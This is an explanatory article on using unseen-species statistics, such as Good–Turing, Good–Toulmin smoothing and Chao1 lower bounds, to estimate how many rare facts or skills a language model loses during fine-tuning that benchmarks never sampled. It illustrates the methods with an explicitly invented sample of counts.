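# Estimating how many rare capabilities a language model loses in fine-tuning when no test ever sampled them

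## What is being counted, and why tests miss it

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developers first *pretrain* it by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a very large body of text well. *Fine-tuning* is a later, shorter round of training on a smaller, more selective set of texts, which may be meant to make the model follow instructions, teach it a specialty or stop it answering certain requests. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already had. Researchers call this forgetting, and they usually look for it by giving the model the same test before and after fine-tuning. The test covers only the facts and skills that somebody thought to include, so it can't show how many others were lost. Statisticians in other fields face a similar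 problem when they estimate how many butterfly species a naturalist failed to catch, or how many words Shakespeare knew but never used.

### Losses behind a steady score

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) tested a model's recall of very obscure facts. Every term in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, has a code, such as GO:0005634 for "nucleus". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gave the right code for 43 of 800 sampled terms. The researchers then fine-tuned it on half of the 800, and it got 24 of the 43 codes wrong at least once during training. Most of the 24 were codes that the training data left out. A general test of a language model would rarely include such codes, so nobody would have noticed these errors if the researchers had not checked for them.

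Meanwhile, the usual scores can hold or even improve. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 15,000 instruction-following examples. Its score on AlpacaEval, a standard test of answer quality, rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, while its accuracy on a separate set of factual questions fell by 2.6 points.

Even on the questions a benchmark contains, an average score can hide losses because gains offset them. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *The Resolution Blind Spot*, put 1,359 multiple-choice questions to a model before and after fine-tuning it to teach computer science in Chinese. The best fine-tuned version scored 70.79% against 70.86% for the original, a difference of one question. Yet 50 answers had gone from right to wrong and 49 from wrong to right. A falling score understates the loss in the same way. *Synthesis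 by Design* (2025), a paper on generating training data, reports a drop of 6.5 points on a mathematics benchmark, but 9.1% of the questions had flipped from right to wrong, so about 2.6% must have flipped from wrong to right. For many purposes, the gains don't compensate for the losses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

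Some flips on a multiple-choice test are not lost facts, because the earlier right answer was a lucky guess. Harmon and colleagues' correction assumes that a model picks at random, with equal probability, among the k options whenever it lacks the answer, and picks again after fine-tuning. If a is the accuracy before and b the accuracy after, luck turns a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b) of all answers from right to wrong. With Zhang and Fan's figures and four options, that is 2.8% of the questions, or about 39 of the 50. The true number is probably lower, because Zhang and Fan took each model's most probable option, and a lightly tuned model will often repeat the original model's guess.

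Comparing answers one by one keeps gains from hiding losses, but only for items in the test. *InstructReplay* (2026), which proposes a way to teach a model new facts with less damage, follows common practice and defines forgetting as the mean decline over fixed subsets of five benchmarks. These cover instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. A model could lose every Gene Ontology code it had and still show zero forgetting by this measure. The gaps in test coverage are also not random. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of rare knowledge, observe that benchmark makers often take their questions from standardized exams and Wikipedia trivia, which leaves out local histories, indigenous botanical knowledge and niche technical specifications. Enlarging a benchmark helps only with the items added.

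### Species, specimens and singletons

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet came back from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would yield. Corbet's only data were the number of species he had caught once, the number he had caught twice, and so on. Eriksson (2026) traces the field to this question in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*.

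An *item* is one countable thing that a language model can do or state, such as a named theorem or a solvable task, and it corresponds to a species. A *draw* is one observation from a fixed sampling procedure and corresponds to a specimen. The *original model* and the *tuned model* are the same model before and after fine-tuning. Suppose someone asks the original model to name theorems until it has given 20 answers, including repeats. It names the Pythagorean theorem nine times, Bayes's theorem five times, Fermat's little theorem and Stokes's theorem twice each, and Ramsey's theorem and Sylow's theorem once each. The sample has n = 20 draws and six distinct items. Its *frequency counts* are f1 = 2, f2 = 2, f5 = 1 and f9 = 1, where f1 is the number of distinct items seen exactly once, f2 the number seen exactly twice, and so on. The items seen exactly once, here Ramsey's and Sylow's theorems,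 are called *singletons*.

Somebody has to decide what counts as the same item. "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem" are plainly the same. Skills are harder, since one person might count solving quadratic equations as one skill and another might count it as three, and every later count depends on that decision.

An item that comes up with probability p on each draw is missed in n independent draws with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np). *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the formula for the case where all types are equally common. If an item has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of missing it in 10,000 draws is about 37%, and so is the chance of seeing it exactly once. A sample with many items seen only once therefore suggests that many others of similar frequency were missed.

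### Three ways of drawing a sample

A model produces text one token at a time. Under deterministic decoding, the software always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt yields the same answer. Under *sampling*, it picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and lower values favor the likelier tokens. Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before choosing. Badhe and colleagues note that this can cut off correct but rare answers, in which case they will never appear, however many samples are drawn. The definition of the sampling procedure therefore includes these settings as well as the prompt.

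**Listing.** One can ask the model to name items and count each name as a draw. "Rare" then means that the model seldom names the item unprompted. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, note that a model may know a rare theorem and still not name it in hundreds of such requests. How often the model names an item depends heavily on the wording of the request. Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Canonical Order Problem*, found that Gemma-3 12B, when asked for the 16 German states, will most likely list them all in alphabetical order. When it has to continue from a random nine of the states, it tends to leave out Bremen. Bremen is therefore common under one request and rare under the other, although the model is the same. The names in a list also depend on each other, because a list normally has no repeats. Eriksson has the same problem with butterflies,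 which cluster, and prefers to treat whole days of trapping as independent rather than single specimens. The equivalent for a language model would be to treat whole lists as independent.

**Drawing tasks.** An evaluator can instead pick tasks at random from a fixed distribution, such as users' requests, and record an item whenever the model passes a task that calls for it. An item is then rare if few tasks call for it, so its frequency depends more on the users than on the model. A Gene Ontology code might come up once in ten million requests even though the model gives it correctly every time. This method helps when comparing the original and tuned models because the distribution of tasks stays the same for both. By contrast, fine-tuning can change how often a model names a theorem in its lists without making the model lose the theorem.

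**Repeating attempts.** Finally, one can repeat a single task many times at a temperature above zero. Each attempt is a draw, the items are the distinct answers or solutions, and a rare item is one that few attempts produce. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi made 50 attempts at each ontology term at temperature 1, and credited the model with latent knowledge of a code if at least one attempt was right. Even many failed attempts don't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of knowledge that models hold but do not express, describes what it calls extreme cases of hidden knowledge, in which 1,000 attempts never produced the correct answer although the model ranked it above every incorrect candidate.

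An item can be rare under one of these procedures and common under another. A model may almost never include a theorem in its lists, yet state it immediately when a student asks for it by name. Any statement about "rare capabilities" is therefore incomplete without the procedure under which they are rare.

### Missing mass, new items and richness

Corbet's question is easy to confuse with two others, and Eriksson distinguishes the three by the length of the return trip. If the trip ends after a single catch, the quantity to estimate is the *missing mass*, the probability that the next draw is an item not yet seen. This equals the combined probability of all unseen items (*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials*, 2026). If the trip has a definite length, as in Corbet's question, the quantity is the number of new items it will bring. That length divided by the size of the existing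 sample is the *extrapolation factor* t, so t = 1 means a second sample as large as the first. If the trip never ends, it finds every item, and the quantity is *richness*, the total number of distinct items, seen and unseen. Eriksson's software example contrasts the bugs that users will run into in a given period with all the bugs that exist.

Two models with the same missing mass can have very different numbers of unseen items. If each has a missing mass of 1%, one might have ten unseen items, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the other a million, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. Over the next 1,000 draws, the first model would show about six new items and the second about ten. Chance could easily produce that difference, even though the second model has 100,000 times as many unseen items. A sample can therefore set an upper limit on the total frequency of the items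 it missed, but without further assumptions it can set only a lower limit on their number.

### Erased items and hidden ones

When the tuned model fails on an item that the original model passed, fine-tuning may have erased the relevant knowledge from the weights, or the knowledge may still be there but the model no longer uses it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the old data, tested it on the other half, and concluded that the old knowledge had survived.

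Both things can happen in a single run. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new ones that resembled only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw those biographies again, and then slowly declined. The researchers traced the collapse to a shift that moved all the old facts in the same direction inside the network and left their relations to each other largely intact. When they subtracted the shift, the collapse disappeared. The later decline came from accumulating changes to individual facts, which did destroy knowledge. A test given at one moment in training cannot distinguish these two kinds of loss. Some of the 24 Gene Ontology codes that went wrong may therefore have come back.

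Models that have not just been fine-tuned show a similar gap between storage and recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage before it. By that standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts tested. Without intermediate reasoning, they could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of the facts, and they failed most often on obscure ones. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found that supplying only the first token of the correct answer corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors that 16 open models made on longer answers. The token gives away part of the answer, so the models may not have stored every fact they then got right.

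*Elicitation* is the prompting and other effort used to bring out what a model can do. In many cases, whether the tuned model passes depends on how much elicitation the tester applies, so losses are defined relative to a stated test. A *lost item* is an item of the original model that the tuned model fails under that test, and a *retained item* is one that it passes. A lost item may be erased or only hidden.

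Suppose someone samples the original model and tests the tuned model on every item in the sample. This produces a list of retained items and a list of lost ones. The original model also had items that the sample missed, and fine-tuning may have removed some of those too. The quantity to estimate is the number of these unsampled items that are absent from the tuned model. The sampling procedure determines which items count as unsampled, and the test determines which count as absent. We still have to estimate how many unsampled items there were to lose, and the main evidence for that is the frequency counts of the sampled items.

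## Predicting what further sampling would reveal

Suppose an evaluator takes 10,000 draws from an original model and finds 2,000 distinct items. Of these, 600 appear once (f1), 240 twice (f2), 130 three times (f3) and 80 four times (f4). The other 950 appear five times or more. Later sections reuse this invented example. The frequency counts give a good estimate of the chance that the next draw produces a new item, and a fair estimate of how many new items another 10,000 draws would find. Predictions for many more draws than that depend on assumptions about items too rare to appear in the sample.

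### The next draw

If we set aside one of the 10,000 draws at random, its item is absent from the other 9,999 exactly when it is a singleton. Since 600 of the draws are singletons, the chance of this is about 6%. The next draw is in nearly the same position, with 10,000 draws to compare against instead of 9,999, so the estimated missing mass is f1/n, or 6%. This is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025, *Besting Good–Turing*).

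An item with probability p is missing from n draws with probability (1 − p)^n, and when missing it contributes p to the missing mass. The expected missing mass is therefore the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all items. The same item is a singleton with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), so the expected value of f1/n is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1). The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p in each term, which is very close to 1 for any item rare enough to be missed. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that the expected missing mass after n draws exactly equals the expected number of singletons in n + 1 draws, divided by n + 1. They also derive a series of corrections to f1/n, the first of which subtracts f2 divided by the number of possible pairs of draws. With 240 items seen twice and about 50 million pairs, this correction lowers the 6% estimate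 by about 0.0005 percentage points.

Singletons are informative because items common enough to turn up many times were very unlikely to be missed, while rare items produce singletons in proportion to their total frequency. The million unseen items in the earlier example, which together make up 1% of all draws, would add about 100 singletons to a sample of 10,000. So would ten thousand items with a probability of 1 in a million each. The number of singletons therefore depends on how often rare items come up in total, and hardly at all on how many of them there are. As a first upper limit, the unsampled items lost in fine-tuning can't have made up more than about 6% of the original model's draws, because all the unsampled items together made up about that much.

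The same reasoning applies to items the sample does contain. Items seen exactly k times have an estimated total probability of (k + 1) × f(k+1)/n. For the singletons, that is 2 × 240/10,000, or 4.8%, although they made up 6% of the sample, so an item seen once is, on average, a little rarer than its single appearance suggests. Han and colleagues prove that Good–Turing is not the best way to estimate the probability of every item, and their method outperforms it on English text and census surnames. Their criticism concerns the whole distribution and does not affect f1/n as an estimate of the missing mass.

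### How far off the 6% can be

McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003 how far the estimate can stray from the truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate their result, because they use singletons in training data to predict how often a model will make up facts. With probability at least 1 − γ, the missing mass differs from f1/n by no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n).

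The proof adds up three possible errors. First, f1/n is too high on average, by at most 1/n. Second, the missing mass varies from sample to sample because it depends on which items were drawn. Third, f1/n also varies, but replacing one draw can change it by at most 2/n, which limits the variation. The second and third errors contribute 1 and √2 times the square root, and 1 + √2 is just under 2.42.

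For the invented data and γ = 0.05, the formula gives 5.1 percentage points, so the missing mass is between 0.9% and 11.1% with at least 95% probability. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The bound requires independent draws from the same distribution, which successive names in one list are not. It holds for any pattern of frequencies, even with infinitely many items.

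The earlier bound has to be wide because it is guaranteed for every possible distribution. If the number of appearances of each item is independent of the others, the counts give an approximate standard error of √(f1 + 2f2)/n, which is 0.33 percentage points here. The evaluator could then expect the missing mass to lie between about 5.4% and 6.6%, though this narrower range is an approximation for large samples.

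In a small sample, neither the standard error nor the guaranteed bound helps much. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers had six distinct meanings; three appeared once and two appeared twice. Good–Turing gives a missing mass of 3/15, or 20%, close to the 21% that they treat as the true value. But the standard error is about 18 percentage points and the guaranteed bound exceeds 100, so the near match was largely luck. One more singleton would have raised the estimate to 27%. Their remedy pulls the estimate towards 50%, more strongly when singletons make up more of the sample. In their simulations, its missing-mass error was about the same overall as that of plain Good–Turing.

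### Up to twice the sample

Predicting how many new items a longer run will find is harder than predicting the chance of finding one. Eriksson divides such predictions into three ranges according to the extrapolation factor t, which is the size of the further sample divided by the size of the first. In the near range, t is at most 1. The intermediate range runs from 1 to roughly the natural logarithm of the first sample's size, which is 9.2 for 10,000 draws. The distant range lies beyond that.

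For the near range, Good and G. H. Toulmin published a formula in 1956. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) derives it as follows. Let λ = np be the expected number of times that an item appears in the n draws. For a rare item, the probability of appearing exactly k times is close to e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, the Poisson distribution. The item is absent from the first sample with probability e^(−λ) and appears at least once in a further tn draws with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The expected number of new items is therefore the sum of e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)) over all items.

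The part in parentheses can be expanded as tλ − t²λ²/2! + t³λ³/3! − .... Multiplying by e^(−λ) turns the first term into t times the chance of seeing the item exactly once, the second into t² times the chance of seeing it exactly twice, and so on. Summed over all items, these chances are the expected frequency counts. Replacing the expected counts with the observed ones gives the Good–Toulmin estimator:

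number of new items ≈ t·f1 − t²·f2 + t³·f3 − t⁴·f4 + ...

The first term is the number of new items that would turn up if the present rate, f1/n per draw, held for all tn draws. This is an overestimate because each discovery leaves fewer items to discover, and the later terms correct for it. The first term is therefore a ceiling on the expected number of new items, which is at most about 600 from 10,000 more draws and at most about 1,800 from 30,000 more. For a single further draw, t = 1/n, and the series reduces to f1/n apart from a negligible remainder.

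Corbet caught 118 butterfly species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) reproduces his table up to 15 catches, and the alternating sum of those counts, 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + ..., is 75. The estimator therefore predicts that another two years of trapping would have yielded about 75 new species.

For the invented data at t = 1, the first four terms give 600 − 240 + 130 − 80 = 410 new items. The full series also includes f5, f6 and later counts, and if these keep falling, the total must lie between 410 and 490, the sum of the first three terms. At t = 0.5, the higher powers of t are so small that the missing terms add little, and the estimate is 251 to 254.

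Eriksson shows that little improvement on Good–Toulmin is possible. Whatever the distribution, its expected squared error is at most t(1 + t)n when t is no more than 1, and no method can guarantee less than tn. For 10,000 draws and t = 1, these limits give typical errors of about 141 and 100 items. He also considers other formulas with two natural properties. Predictions for two places with no species in common should add up to the prediction from the combined data, and the formula should depend on the frequency counts and t but not separately on the sample size. For every such formula except Good–Toulmin, the worst-case error shrinks no faster as the sample grows than the worst-case error of always predicting zero.

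Until recently, nobody had a well-founded way to attach a margin of error to the prediction. Practitioners would estimate the whole distribution and simulate further samples from it, with no guarantee that the resulting range was right. Eriksson proves that for large samples the error follows a normal distribution, and that its variance is approximately the predicted number of new items plus the series t²f1 + t⁴f2 + t⁶f3 + ⋯. At t = 1 every power of t is 1, so the series adds up to the 2,000 items seen. The variance is 410 + 2,000 = 2,410, the standard error is 49, and the 95% prediction interval runs from about 314 to 506 new items. Like the estimate itself, this interval applies only if the further draws resemble the first ones. Efron and Thisted warn that their predictions about Shakespeare's vocabulary would not hold if the newly discovered works were all business letters. Similarly,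 the evaluator's 410 is a prediction for the same model under the same prompt and sampling settings.

### Why the series breaks down

At t = 3, the same four terms give 1,800 − 2,160 + 3,510 − 6,480 = −3,330 new items, which is impossible. Adding more terms would not help, because t^k grows faster than the counts shrink. If f5 were 55, the fifth term would add 13,365 and change the estimate to +10,035. The result therefore depends mostly on items seen many times, which are almost irrelevant to what remains to be found. A single item seen ten times lowers the estimate by 59,049 at t = 3.

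Orlitsky and colleagues point out that, under the Poisson model, the formula is the only estimator that is unbiased for every distribution, even when t exceeds 1. But individual estimates vary so widely that being right on average is of no use. They give an example with two items, each with a probability of one half. If each item appears ten times in 20 draws, there are no new items left to discover, yet for t = 2 the formula predicts −2,048 of them.

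Cutting the series off after a fixed number of terms does not solve the problem either. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that for any t above 1 and any cutoff, some distribution makes the truncated sum badly wrong, no matter how large the sample is. But the error usually changes sign each time the cutoff moves by one term, which suggests a remedy.

### Smoothing

Smoothing averages the sums at several cutoffs so that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Good and Toulmin had suggested controlling the series with a classical method called Euler's transformation, and Efron and Thisted noticed that this is such an average. Its weights are the probabilities of getting 0, 1, 2, ... heads in a fixed number of tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + t). Orlitsky and colleagues found that a probability of 2/(t + 2) works better. For the invented data at t = 3, the two probabilities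 of heads are 0.25 and 0.4, and four tosses give the following weights.

| Terms kept | Sum at t = 3 | Weight, Efron and Thisted | Weight, Orlitsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| 1 | 1,800 | 42.2% | 34.6% |
| 2 | −360 | 21.1% | 34.6% |
| 3 | 3,150 | 4.7% | 15.4% |
| 4 | −3,330 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Weighted average | | 818 | 896 |

Both averages are plausible because they are well below the ceiling of 1,800 and above the 410 to 490 expected from the first 10,000 further draws.

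Using too many tosses brings the wild terms back. On Shakespeare's word counts at t = 10, Efron and Thisted estimated 45,188 new words with a standard error of 3,994 from nine tosses, and 53,867 with a standard error of 702,566 from nineteen. Using few tosses biases the average. With nine tosses at t = 10, the estimate could in the worst case be too low by more than four times the number of distinct words in the sample. To balance the two errors, Orlitsky and colleagues set the number of tosses for their preferred weights at about half the base-3 logarithm of nt²/(t − 1). This is 4.9 for the invented data, and Eriksson's practice of rounding down gives the four tosses in the table.

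### The logarithmic limit

Smoothing extends the range of the prediction, but for a fixed error, t can grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size n. Orlitsky and colleagues measure error on the worst-case distribution, as the mean squared error divided by (tn)², the square of the largest possible number of new items. For smoothed estimators, this relative error is at most about n^(−1/t), and they prove that no estimator can do better than n^(−c/t) for some constant c. To keep n^(−1/t) at 0.1, for example, t can be 4 with 10,000 draws, 6 with a million and 8 with 100 million.

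Eriksson reports that Polyanskiy and Wu showed in 2019 that, when t stays fixed, the best possible rate at which the error can shrink is n^(−2/(t+1)), up to logarithmic factors. At t = 3 and n = 10,000, that equals 0.01. If we ignore the constants, its square root multiplied by the 30,000 further draws gives an error of about 3,000 items, which is larger than the ceiling of 1,800 from the singletons. The worst-case theory therefore provides no useful margin of error for a sample of this size at t = 3, and the case for smoothing depends on how it performs on realistic data.

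The older methods' prediction intervals are less reliable than their point estimates suggest. Eriksson proposes an estimator that chooses the weights on f1, f2, f3 and so on by minimizing a bound on the worst-case error. He tested how often nominal 95% prediction intervals contained the true number of new items, using samples of about 1,000 draws. With words drawn at random from *Hamlet*, the intervals around his estimator contained the true number 94.7% of the time at t = 2 and 95.5% at t = 5. Intervals built the same way around Orlitsky and colleagues' smoothed estimator did so 86.4% and 14.7% of the time. With surnames from the US census, the smoothed estimator's intervals at t = 5 essentially never contained the true number.

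These intervals ignore bias, so how often they contain the true number depends on the distribution. For 5,000 equally common items at t = 5, even Eriksson's intervals contained it only 78.3% of the time. An evaluator who wants to predict a few sample sizes ahead would do better with his estimator, provided the items have a long tail of rare cases, as words and surnames do.

### Further ahead with a power law

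Predicting beyond the logarithmic limit requires an assumption about the items too rare to have appeared in the sample. The usual assumption is a power law, in which the number of items with probability above x grows in proportion to x^(−α) as x gets smaller, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. A larger α means a longer tail of rare items. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, argue that such an assumption is often worth making, because methods designed for the worst possible distribution can be unreliable on ordinary ones.

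Under a power law, the number of distinct items in a sample of n draws grows in proportion to n^α. Multiplying the sample size by 1 + t multiplies the number of items by (1 + t)^α. If the sample contains S distinct items, the expected number of new ones is

S × ((1 + t)^α − 1).

We can also estimate α from the counts. If the number of distinct items S grows in proportion to n^α, new items appear at a rate of αS/n per draw. The Good–Turing estimate of this rate is f1/n. Setting the two equal gives α = f1/S, the share of distinct items that are singletons. Corbet had already remarked that this share seemed to stay constant as his collection grew.

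In the invented data, α = 600/2,000 = 0.3. The rule predicts 462 new items at t = 1, between the Good–Toulmin limits of 410 and 490. At t = 3 it predicts 1,031, somewhat more than the smoothed estimates. At t = 9, after 100,000 draws in all, it predicts 1,991, so the number of known items would roughly double. Eriksson's prediction intervals for this rule are about ±113 items at t = 3 and ±214 at t = 9. They are narrow because they account only for random variation in sampling and assume that the power law holds.

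Favaro and Naulet (2021), in *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations*, used a more elaborate estimator of α and proved that prediction remains possible until the logarithm of t is about n^(α/2), apart from a logarithmic factor. They also proved that no method can predict further. Eriksson obtains nearly the same reach and accuracy with the simple ratio f1/S, which also did better than their estimator on most of his data. For the invented sample, n^(α/2) is about 4, which would put the limit at a t of roughly 50. The rule improves slowly with more data when α is small. At α = 0.3, halving the relative error would take a hundred times as many draws.

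Bayesian statisticians build the same assumption into a prior distribution called the Pitman–Yor process, which Balocchi and colleagues review. In this model, the probability that the next draw is new equals (θ + αS)/(θ + n), where θ is a second parameter. With θ = 0 and α = f1/S, the probability is again f1/n. Balocchi and colleagues prove that data can determine α as the sample grows but can never determine θ, and they advise caution with results that depend on θ.

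The power law can be checked against the counts already in hand. With α = 0.3 and 2,000 items, it implies about 600 singletons, 210 items seen twice, 119 seen three times and 80 seen four times. The invented counts of 600, 240, 130 and 80 are fairly close. Eriksson compared the methods on real data from *Hamlet*, butterfly records, messages on a social network, genome fragments and packs of trading cards. Neither the power-law rules nor the estimators without that assumption were consistently better, even at large t, where the theory favors the power law. For the messages, the order of the data mattered most. Shuffling them gave completely different results from keeping their true order, which suggests that the early messages were not a fair sample of the later ones.

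A good fit to the sample can't show that the pattern continues among much rarer items. A power law with α above 0 implies infinitely many items, so the predicted total keeps rising as long as sampling continues. If the original model had 3,500 items, only 1,500 would remain to be found, and the prediction of 1,991 at t = 9 would be impossible. Efron and Thisted had the same difficulty with a related formula. It matched Shakespeare's word counts almost perfectly but implied an unlimited vocabulary, so they knew it must ultimately fail.

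## Why the total count has a lower bound but no upper bound

The frequency counts set a minimum for the total number of items the original model has, however the frequencies of the rare items vary. They set no maximum, because the model could have any number of further items too rare to turn up in a sample of realistic size. A power law can't settle the total either, since it can fit the counts well and still imply infinitely many items.

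### A minimum from two counts

In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao proposed a lower bound on the number of unseen items, which statisticians now call Chao1:

number of unseen items ≥ f1² / (2 × f2)

For the invented data, this is 600²/480 = 750. Together with the 2,000 items already seen, the original model would have at least 2,750.

The preprint *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* derives the bound from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Under this inequality, when two lists of numbers are multiplied pair by pair, the square of the sum of the products is at most the product of the two lists' sums of squares. As before, λ = np is an item's expected number of appearances, which can differ between items. The Poisson probabilities that an item appears never, once and twice are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Summing each probability over all items gives E0, E1 and E2, the expected numbers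 of items seen never, once and twice.

We give each item two numbers, √(e^(−λ)) and λ√(e^(−λ)). The squares of the first add up to E0, the squares of the second add up to 2 × E2, and the products add up to E1. The inequality therefore gives E1² ≤ E0 × 2 × E2, or E0 ≥ E1²/(2 × E2). Chao1 replaces the expected counts with the observed ones.

That last step adds sampling error, so the 750 is an estimate of a lower bound and could be too high. If each item's number of appearances is independent of the others', the standard error is at most about 78. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence can therefore claim only that there are at least about 620 unseen items.

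The same figure follows from average frequencies. The singletons in the invented sample have an estimated total probability of 4.8%, an average of 0.008% each. If the unseen items had the same average frequency, 750 of them would make up the missing mass of 6%. But unseen items are usually rarer than singletons, because a sample is more likely to miss rarer items, so it takes more than 750 of them.

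### How far the minimum can fall short

Chao1 is close to the true count when the rare items are all about equally frequent, or when singletons and unseen items have about the same average frequency. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) state both conditions in *Forgotten Books*, their study of lost medieval literature. The shortfall depends on how much λ varies among the unseen items. If v is the variance of λ among them divided by the square of its mean, the expected number of unseen items is (1 + v) times the bound. For example, when the standard deviation is twice the mean, the expected number is five times the bound.

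The gap is larger for the answers about oil producers that Vipulanandan and colleagues collected from a language model. With f1 = 3 and f2 = 2, Chao1 gives 2.25 unseen answers. The researchers assumed a population with 21 unseen answers, each with a probability of 1%. The three singletons had assumed probabilities of 13% to 15%, so they were poor guides to the frequency of the unseen answers.

The gap can be far wider without changing the counts. If the million very rare items in the first section's example supplied 100 of the 600 singletons, about a million items would remain unseen, and Chao1 would still give 750.

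Using more of the counts can raise the minimum. Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, developed a rising sequence of lower bounds that starts with Chao1. Chao1 is the number of unseen items there would be if every item had the same frequency and the population reproduced f1 and f2. The next bound allows two frequencies and reproduces f1 to f4. For the invented data, it raises the minimum from 750 to about 1,126. In a sample of 2,586 gene fragments from 1,825 different genes, Chao1 puts the total at about 5,889 genes, and Mao and Lindsay's two-frequency estimate is 7,392. The sequence would approach the true number if the expected counts were known exactly, but with real counts each further bound is harder to estimate because its variance is larger.

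### Why no formula gives a maximum

Suppose a larger model has every item of the original model plus a million others with a combined probability of one in a billion. Someone who takes 600,000 draws, 60 times as many as in the invented sample, has only about a 0.06% chance of seeing any of the extra items. In the other 99.94% of cases, no one could tell from the sample which of the two models it came from.

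Suppose a formula gives an upper limit on the number of items, and the limit is guaranteed to be high enough at least 95% of the time for every possible model. For the larger model, the limit must be above a million in at least 95% of samples. The original model produces practically the same samples, so its limit must also be above a million in at least 94.94% of them, even if it has only 2,750 items. The same argument works with a trillion extra items, or with a smaller combined probability. To keep the guarantee, the formula must therefore return infinity in at least 95% of samples.

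Mao and Lindsay prove this formally for the odds that a sample misses an item, which determine the ratio of unseen to seen items. Any upper limit on these odds with guaranteed 95% confidence must be infinite with at least 95% probability. Their result for the number of items is slightly weaker, because in their model the number of distinct items seen gives a little information about the total. They also show that if an interval for the odds always has a finite upper end for even one population, its chance of containing the true value can be as low as zero for others. A two-sided interval around Chao1 therefore describes the error in estimating the lower bound, not the range in which the true number lies.

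Better methods can't remove this limit. Mao and Lindsay prove that as the bias of an estimator of the odds approaches zero, its variance grows without bound for some populations close to the true one. I. J. Good, whom they quote, had already concluded informally that statisticians could usually find only a lower bound, because there might well be "a very large number of extremely rare species".

In some kinds of study, even perfectly accurate counts would leave the total undetermined. *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (Mao, 2008) gives an example from epidemiology in which researchers had three chances to record each person. They recorded 187 people once, 56 twice and 28 all three times. Mao constructed populations with 209, 234, 263 and 297 unrecorded people, in which some people were harder to record than others, and all of them reproduced the three counts exactly. A version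 of Chao's lower bound for three occasions gives 208 unrecorded people. The statistician William Link had concluded that without strong assumptions, researchers can learn essentially nothing from such counts about the number unseen. Mao considers this too pessimistic, since a lower bound can still help someone plan health services.

### What a minimum frequency would change

An upper bound becomes possible if every item has a probability of at least p. Each unseen item then takes up at least p of the missing mass, so

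number of unseen items ≤ missing mass / p.

If the original model produced every item with a probability of at least one in a million per draw, the estimated missing mass of 6% could contain at most 60,000 unseen items. With the guaranteed bound of 11.1% from the previous section, the limit would be 111,000. If the minimum probability were ten times lower, both limits would be ten times higher.

The counts can show that an assumed minimum frequency is too high. If at least 1,126 unseen items share 6% of the probability, their average frequency is at most about 5 in 100,000, so the minimum can't be higher than that. But the counts can't confirm any lower minimum, because items rarer than that would not appear in the sample.

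Theorists usually write the minimum frequency as 1/k, so there can be at most k items. Valiant and Valiant (2017) showed in *Estimating the Unseen* that a sample size proportional to k/log k is enough to estimate the number of distinct items to within a small fixed fraction of k. They also showed that no method can do this with a sample size that grows more slowly. Unlike Good–Turing, their method estimates how many items there are at each frequency.

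Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, showed that estimating the number of distinct items to within εk, where k is the maximum possible number, takes about (k/log k) × log²(1/ε) draws, up to a constant factor. Simply counting the distinct items in the sample can take k × log(1/ε). For k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, their formula for large k suggests that about 154,000 draws would be enough for their estimator, compared with 2.3 million for simple counting. The permitted error is still 100,000 items, because it is a fraction of k and not of the true number, so the estimate would be useless for a model with 3,000 items.

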